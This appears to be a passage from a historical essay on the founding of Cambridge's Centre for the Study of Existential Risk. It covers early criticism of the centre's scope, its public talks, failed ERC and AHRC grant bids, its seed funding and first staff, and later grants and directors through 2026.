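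The complaint about rich countries is harder to dismiss. In Bostrom's terms, the loss of Tuvalu would be local and terminal, like a genocide, and therefore not an existential risk. But a failure of Europe's electricity grid would not be an existential risk either, and Rees discussed such failures prominently in his speech. If the centre was going to include disasters from which humanity as a whole would recover, it needed another reason to exclude the loss of a country to the sea.

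In Newcastle, Rees said that the rich world downplays "what's happening even now in impoverished far-away countries", and called improving the lives of the poorest billion a moral imperative. He expected a pandemic to do the most damage in the growing megacities of the developing world, and said its spread might depend on how quickly a Vietnamese poultry farmer could report a strange sickness. He also named damage to the biosphere as one of two kinds of threat that the public was in denial about. As species die out, he said, "we're destroying the book of life before we've read it". He added that many environmentalists believe the richness of nature has a value beyond its use to people.

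These remarks answer the charge that he cared only about people like himself, but they don't fully answer the charge about research. Rees introduced the register as a response to events "with low probability but catastrophic consequences", and rising seas around Tuvalu are a likely consequence of warming. Even on climate change, Rees thought the best argument for action was the smallish chance of catastrophic warming rather than the moderate warming that scientists expected. A register built on that principle could miss the disasters that poor countries are most likely to suffer.

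### Talks on other people's platforms

The Newcastle speech was one of several occasions in 2013 when a founder spoke about these risks as a guest of another organisation. On 4 October the Oxford Martin School (2013) announced that Rees would also speak at Wired 2013, a technology magazine's conference. Ten days later, in *We must guard against global catastrophes*, Rees (2013) argued on the school's website that society must prepare for the risks of an interconnected world. The school introduced him as a member of its commission on future generations. In *Our final century?*, a film for a 2013 TalkWorks series, Rees warned that new technologies could allow even one person to cause global damage, by "error or terror".

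Price was scheduled to speak on a panel at the Cambridge Festival of Ideas on 29 October. The Lecture List (2013) advertised it as a free event at Robinson College about what happens when events and decisions become too fast for people to perceive, let alone control. Two of the centre's advisers, Shanahan and Hauser, were to join him, along with Jonathan Cave. That made the panel the closest thing to a CSER event that year, but the university's communications office organised it and the research institute RAND Europe sponsored it.

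The centre held its first public lecture, "Existential Risk: Surviving the 21st Century", on 26 February 2014. All three founders spoke. Tallinn had also lectured in Cambridge in February 2012, before the centre existed. CSER (2014) called the 2014 event the centre's "inaugural lecture" and reported that over 300 students, professors and members of the public came to Lady Mitchell Hall. The centre organised it with the Cambridge branches of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give more to charity. CRASSH, the humanities centre that had become CSER's host, also helped.

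The abstract in the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2014) was more hopeful than most of the press coverage, saying that the benefits of technology would be enormous if people could avoid the pitfalls. *Cambridge (England) lecture*, the notice inviting LessWrong readers to the event, said that establishing the centre was "still an ongoing process".

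## The search for money and staff

The process was slow mainly because the founders lacked money. They turned first to public research funders, whose grants pay for particular projects and go to the applications that other scholars rate highest.

### "A New Science of Existential Risk"

After the November 2012 announcement, Price asked FHI whether the two institutes could apply for grants together. He wanted money for CSER's own research and for joint work on human-made risks. FHI had years of experience applying for grants. Carl Shulman, an FHI research associate, described its finances to the American charity evaluator GiveWell, which published its notes as *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (GiveWell, 2013). FHI had a budget of $1.1 million and the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. It won academic grants reliably enough to survive, but the grants often shifted its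 work towards the funders' interests, and repeated applications took a lot of staff time.

In January 2013, the first joint application, "A New Science of Existential Risk", went to the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led research. It named Price, Rees, Bostrom and Partha Dasgupta as principal investigators. Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist on the advisory board, worked on sustainability and the ethics of future generations. The grant would have paid for CSER's first research programme, which was to last five years.

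Ó hÉigeartaigh later told Beckstead that with about £5 million, CSER would do the work described in a large grant application it had recently made. It would hire a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. He almost certainly meant the ERC application, the only large one he mentioned.

He never named the ERC scheme in his public updates, but the details fit the Synergy Grant, a pilot for teams of two to four principal investigators. The ERC's other large grants that year went to individuals. The Synergy deadline was 10 January 2013, according to the University of Lincoln's *ERC Synergy Grants Guide for Applicants for 2013 call published* (2012). Ó hÉigeartaigh had expected a decision at the end of the year, and the ERC announced the Synergy winners on 18 December. If this was the scheme, Price and FHI had less than seven weeks, including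 Christmas, between the press release and the deadline.

They had also picked the ERC's most competitive scheme. The European Research Council's *Annual Report on the ERC activities and achievements in 2013* (2014) gives these figures for the year's main calls:

| ERC scheme | Applications evaluated | Funded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting Grant | 3,255 | 300 | 9.2% |
| Consolidator Grant | 3,604 | 312 | 8.7% |
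| Advanced Grant | 2,363 | 289 | 12.2% |
| Synergy Grant | 427 | 13 | 3.0% |

The ERC judged Synergy applications in two steps, described in *ERC Synergy Grant Panel 2013*. Five panels made the first selection: two for physical sciences and engineering, two for life sciences, and one for all the social sciences and humanities. A new panel of 22 people, including the chairs of the first five, then considered a smaller set of applications and made the final decision. An application from two philosophers, an astronomer and an economist, about dangers from biology and computing, did not fit neatly into any one panel's field.

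By August, the ERC application had passed two rounds and was waiting for a third and final one. The ERC's process had only two steps, so Ó hÉigeartaigh was probably counting stages within them. The application's chances by then must have been a good deal better than 3 per cent. In *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Ó hÉigeartaigh told LessWrong readers that if it succeeded, CSER could expect to hire a full research team the following spring.

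The ERC turned the application down. Ó hÉigeartaigh told a reader that reviewers had ranked it very highly and that it had reached a very late stage. He said it had always been a long shot, because the applicants wanted "a lot of money for what is not a 'traditional' academic discipline".

The unfamiliar subject is a more convincing reason for the refusal than the size of the request. CSER had asked for about £5 million, then roughly €6 million, which was fairly modest for the scheme. The European Commission (2013) put the average Synergy award at €11.5 million, with a maximum of €15 million. The subject may well have counted against the proposal, since the winning projects dealt with such things as resistance to cancer drugs, the Greenland ice sheet and the edges of black holes. But with 13 grants for 427 applications, the panel had to refuse many good proposals, and that is enough to explain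 the refusal without any prejudice against existential risk.

Newcomers were also competing with teams that had applied before, and nine of the 13 winners had entered the previous year's competition. CSER could not reapply in 2014 because the ERC held no Synergy competition that year, as the Lithuanian news site L24 reported in *ERC Synergy Grants 13 frontier research projects to get 150 million*.

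In autumn 2013 CSER also applied to the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder, with the same result: reviewers ranked the application highly, but the council refused it. The high rankings are encouraging for a subject that Price feared his colleagues would think flaky, but the only source for them is Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had good reason to present the refusals favourably. He planned to rework the material for private foundations, several of which he thought might be more willing to support this kind of research.

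### A host and a part-time manager

In August 2013, before the ERC had made its decision, Ó hÉigeartaigh announced that the centre was officially established. Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) would host it and provide logistical support, and Tallinn had given seed funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh would manage its activities for the next six to twelve months, under the founders' guidance, while keeping his job at FHI.

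CSER now had its first member of staff. GiveWell's notes from 25 September list one employee, shared with FHI, and "other possible employees ready for when it gets funding". The employee, Ó hÉigeartaigh, was working for CSER about 30 per cent of the time, or a day and a half a week, judging by what he told Beckstead the next spring. "Employee" is a loose term here, because Tallinn's money paid FHI for part of his time, and FHI could then hire part-time help to cover for him. Still, someone now had the job of getting the centre started. It would have no research staff for another two years.

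His first tasks were to find more grants and follow up possible donors in industry and philanthropy. He also planned lectures, workshops, a fuller website and a quarterly newsletter. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy offered to help with contacts in government. Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offered advice and volunteers. MIRI was Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, renamed that year.

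FHI gave CSER some of a colleague's time even though it was short of managers itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with both institutes, told Beckstead that more managers would substantially increase FHI's output, including Bostrom's. FHI had recently found two very good candidates for project manager but could afford only one. It treated the founding of CSER as one of its highest priorities, even though the two institutes might have competed for the same few funders. Their joint applications gave both a share in any success.

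### Tallinn's money and the case for outside funding

Tallinn's initial seed funding was £60,000, according to Beckstead's notes. It paid for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, the principal investigators' travel, a little administration, the website and workshops. Rees was organising two of the workshops, on risks from emerging technologies, for senior scientists and policymakers.

Tallinn's £60,000 was enough to set up an office but not a research centre. At FHI, a researcher cost about £55,000 a year in salary, office rent and bare essentials, or £77,000 including travel, conferences and a share of administration. The money would therefore have paid for one researcher for about a year, with nothing left for a manager.

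Popular Science reported in 2018 that Tallinn had given close to $200,000, about twice the £60,000 figure (about $100,000). The magazine does not say when he paid the money, so its figure may include later gifts. The £60,000 figure is the better guide to 2013 because it comes from the person who was spending the money and dates from the following spring.

One reader of the August update found it strange that the organisers could not give some money themselves or work as volunteers. The reader complained that the result was "more fighting for funds than actual x-risks resistance". Other organisations in the field had the same problem, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written the most notable work on existential risk without any visible funding.

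Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the founders were giving both time and money. Price and Rees had put a lot of time into recruiting advisers, negotiating with the university, meeting funders and writing applications. Tallinn had provided the seed funding and was even helping to design the website, though Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted him to do less of that because he could be more useful elsewhere. None of the founders could give up his other work, he said, and doing so would have reduced the influence that made them valuable to the centre. He thought it was better to pay someone like himself for the routine work.

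Price and Rees were not rich enough to fund a research centre, and Tallinn was already supporting FHI, MIRI and other organisations. Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that a centre with money from respected academic funders "probably looks more reputable" than one funded mainly by its own organisers. He corrected a reader about Bostrom, whose work on existential risk had received funding from the Oxford Martin School. Yudkowsky also relied on outside money, as a research fellow at an institute supported by donations, some of them from Tallinn.

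The reply deals well with the charge that the founders were not contributing. The point about reputation also fits the rest of their plan to make the subject respectable. An ERC grant would have shown that independent scholars had examined a research proposal and found it good, which Tallinn could not buy with his own money.

In April 2014, CSER was still putting fundraising before research. Outside funding can also draw researchers away from the questions they think most important, as some grants had done at FHI. CSER accepted a long delay, and some loss of freedom later, in return for credibility. Whether that was a good choice depends partly on how urgent the founders thought the risks were. Someone who shared Tallinn's gloomiest view of AI might have preferred to hire two researchers immediately.

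CSER had few other private donors to ask. Shulman told GiveWell that philanthropists in this field cared more about catastrophes in general than about existential ones, and that no major donor seemed to be giving mainly to benefit future generations. He thought that many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, would be interested in giving if GiveWell recommended something. That money was not yet available to CSER, which was only starting to have something a donor could fund.

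### From one manager to a research team

Rees had hoped to announce major funding before the end of 2013, but the next money came in smaller sums. By April 2014 CSER had received another £24,000, which allowed Ó hÉigeartaigh to move to Cambridge and work for the centre four days a week. It had also been promised £50,000 a year, which he expected to last three years. That was £20,000 a year less than a postdoctoral researcher would cost.

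Beckstead asked him what CSER would do with more:

| Additional funding | What CSER would do with it |
|---|---|
| £60,000 to £100,000 | Hire one postdoctoral researcher, with the help of the promised £50,000 a year, and an assistant project manager; hold more workshops |
| £1.5 million to £2 million | Hire a full-time director, four postdoctoral researchers and a half-time administrator for three years |
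| About £5 million | Carry out the large research plan, with eight or nine postdoctoral researchers |

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the centre needed something close to the middle level to start. One researcher working alone for a few years would be a poor test of the idea. Small gifts could still help to win large grants, because a foundation usually paid only half the cost of a project and expected the applicant to find the rest. He was preparing an application for £1.5 million to a major foundation, with an answer due in November 2014. A full-time director would be hard to find even with the money, so Price was likely to take the post for the first three years.

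CSER secured its research grants in 2015. One of them, from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, funded *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a project that Price led from October 2015 to September 2018. Part of the project's aim was to develop a method for studying and managing such risks. Its researchers were to start with a rough model of what this would require, test parts of it, and revise it based on what worked. The project's title replaced "existential" with "extreme technological", which fits the founders' interest in human-made dangers without committing anyone to a forecast of extinction.

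The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*. That was almost three years after the press release and well over a year later than Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped while the ERC application was still under consideration. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) counts one researcher in September 2015 and eight in August 2016, about as many as the ERC grant would have paid for. They included Shahar Avin, who was classifying the ways a global catastrophe could happen; Yang Liu, who worked on decision theory for advanced AI; and Catherine Rhodes, who studied the governance of biotechnology. Others worked on disaster law, population ethics and the culture of science.

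Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then executive director, described the limits of this money in the same update. The first grants leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, which he attributed partly to the centre's leadership, its opportunities and its "initial reputational resources". He wanted later grants to pay for more scientists and technologists. Most of the first grants did not allow the centre to hire administrators or project managers, so it was badly short of both. The grants were also temporary, and without new money CSER's funding would end in September 2018.

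By this time Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had also won a much larger grant for a separate centre. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* credits Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to develop the winning proposal. The grant provided £10 million over ten years, about twice what CSER had asked the ERC for, to create the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with Price as director. The award suggests that the unfamiliarity of the subject, which Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed for the refusal in 2013, could be an advantage with a funder looking for something new. However, the new centre had a wider subject, covering the opportunities of AI as well as its dangers.

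CSER continued after its first grants ended and is still part of the University of Cambridge. Since 2023 it has belonged to the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with the Leverhulme centre. Its website lists a full-time team of fourteen, but that figure may be some years old, since Popular Science reported "20-odd" researchers in 2018.

The centre also continued to need donors for posts that research grants would not cover. When CSER (2023) named the historian Matthew Connelly as its next director, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with dangerous technologies, funded the five-year post. According to *University of Cambridge* (Future of Life Institute), a summary of the institute's $1 million grant, the centre could not have recruited a director without this support. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been interim director, stayed at CSER to work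 on AI governance.

The political scientist S. M. Amadae succeeded Connelly as director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. She was still director in 2026. She studies nuclear war, climate change and how AI affects people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. In May 2026 the centre launched an open textbook and course on nuclear weapons, which the university announced in *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*.
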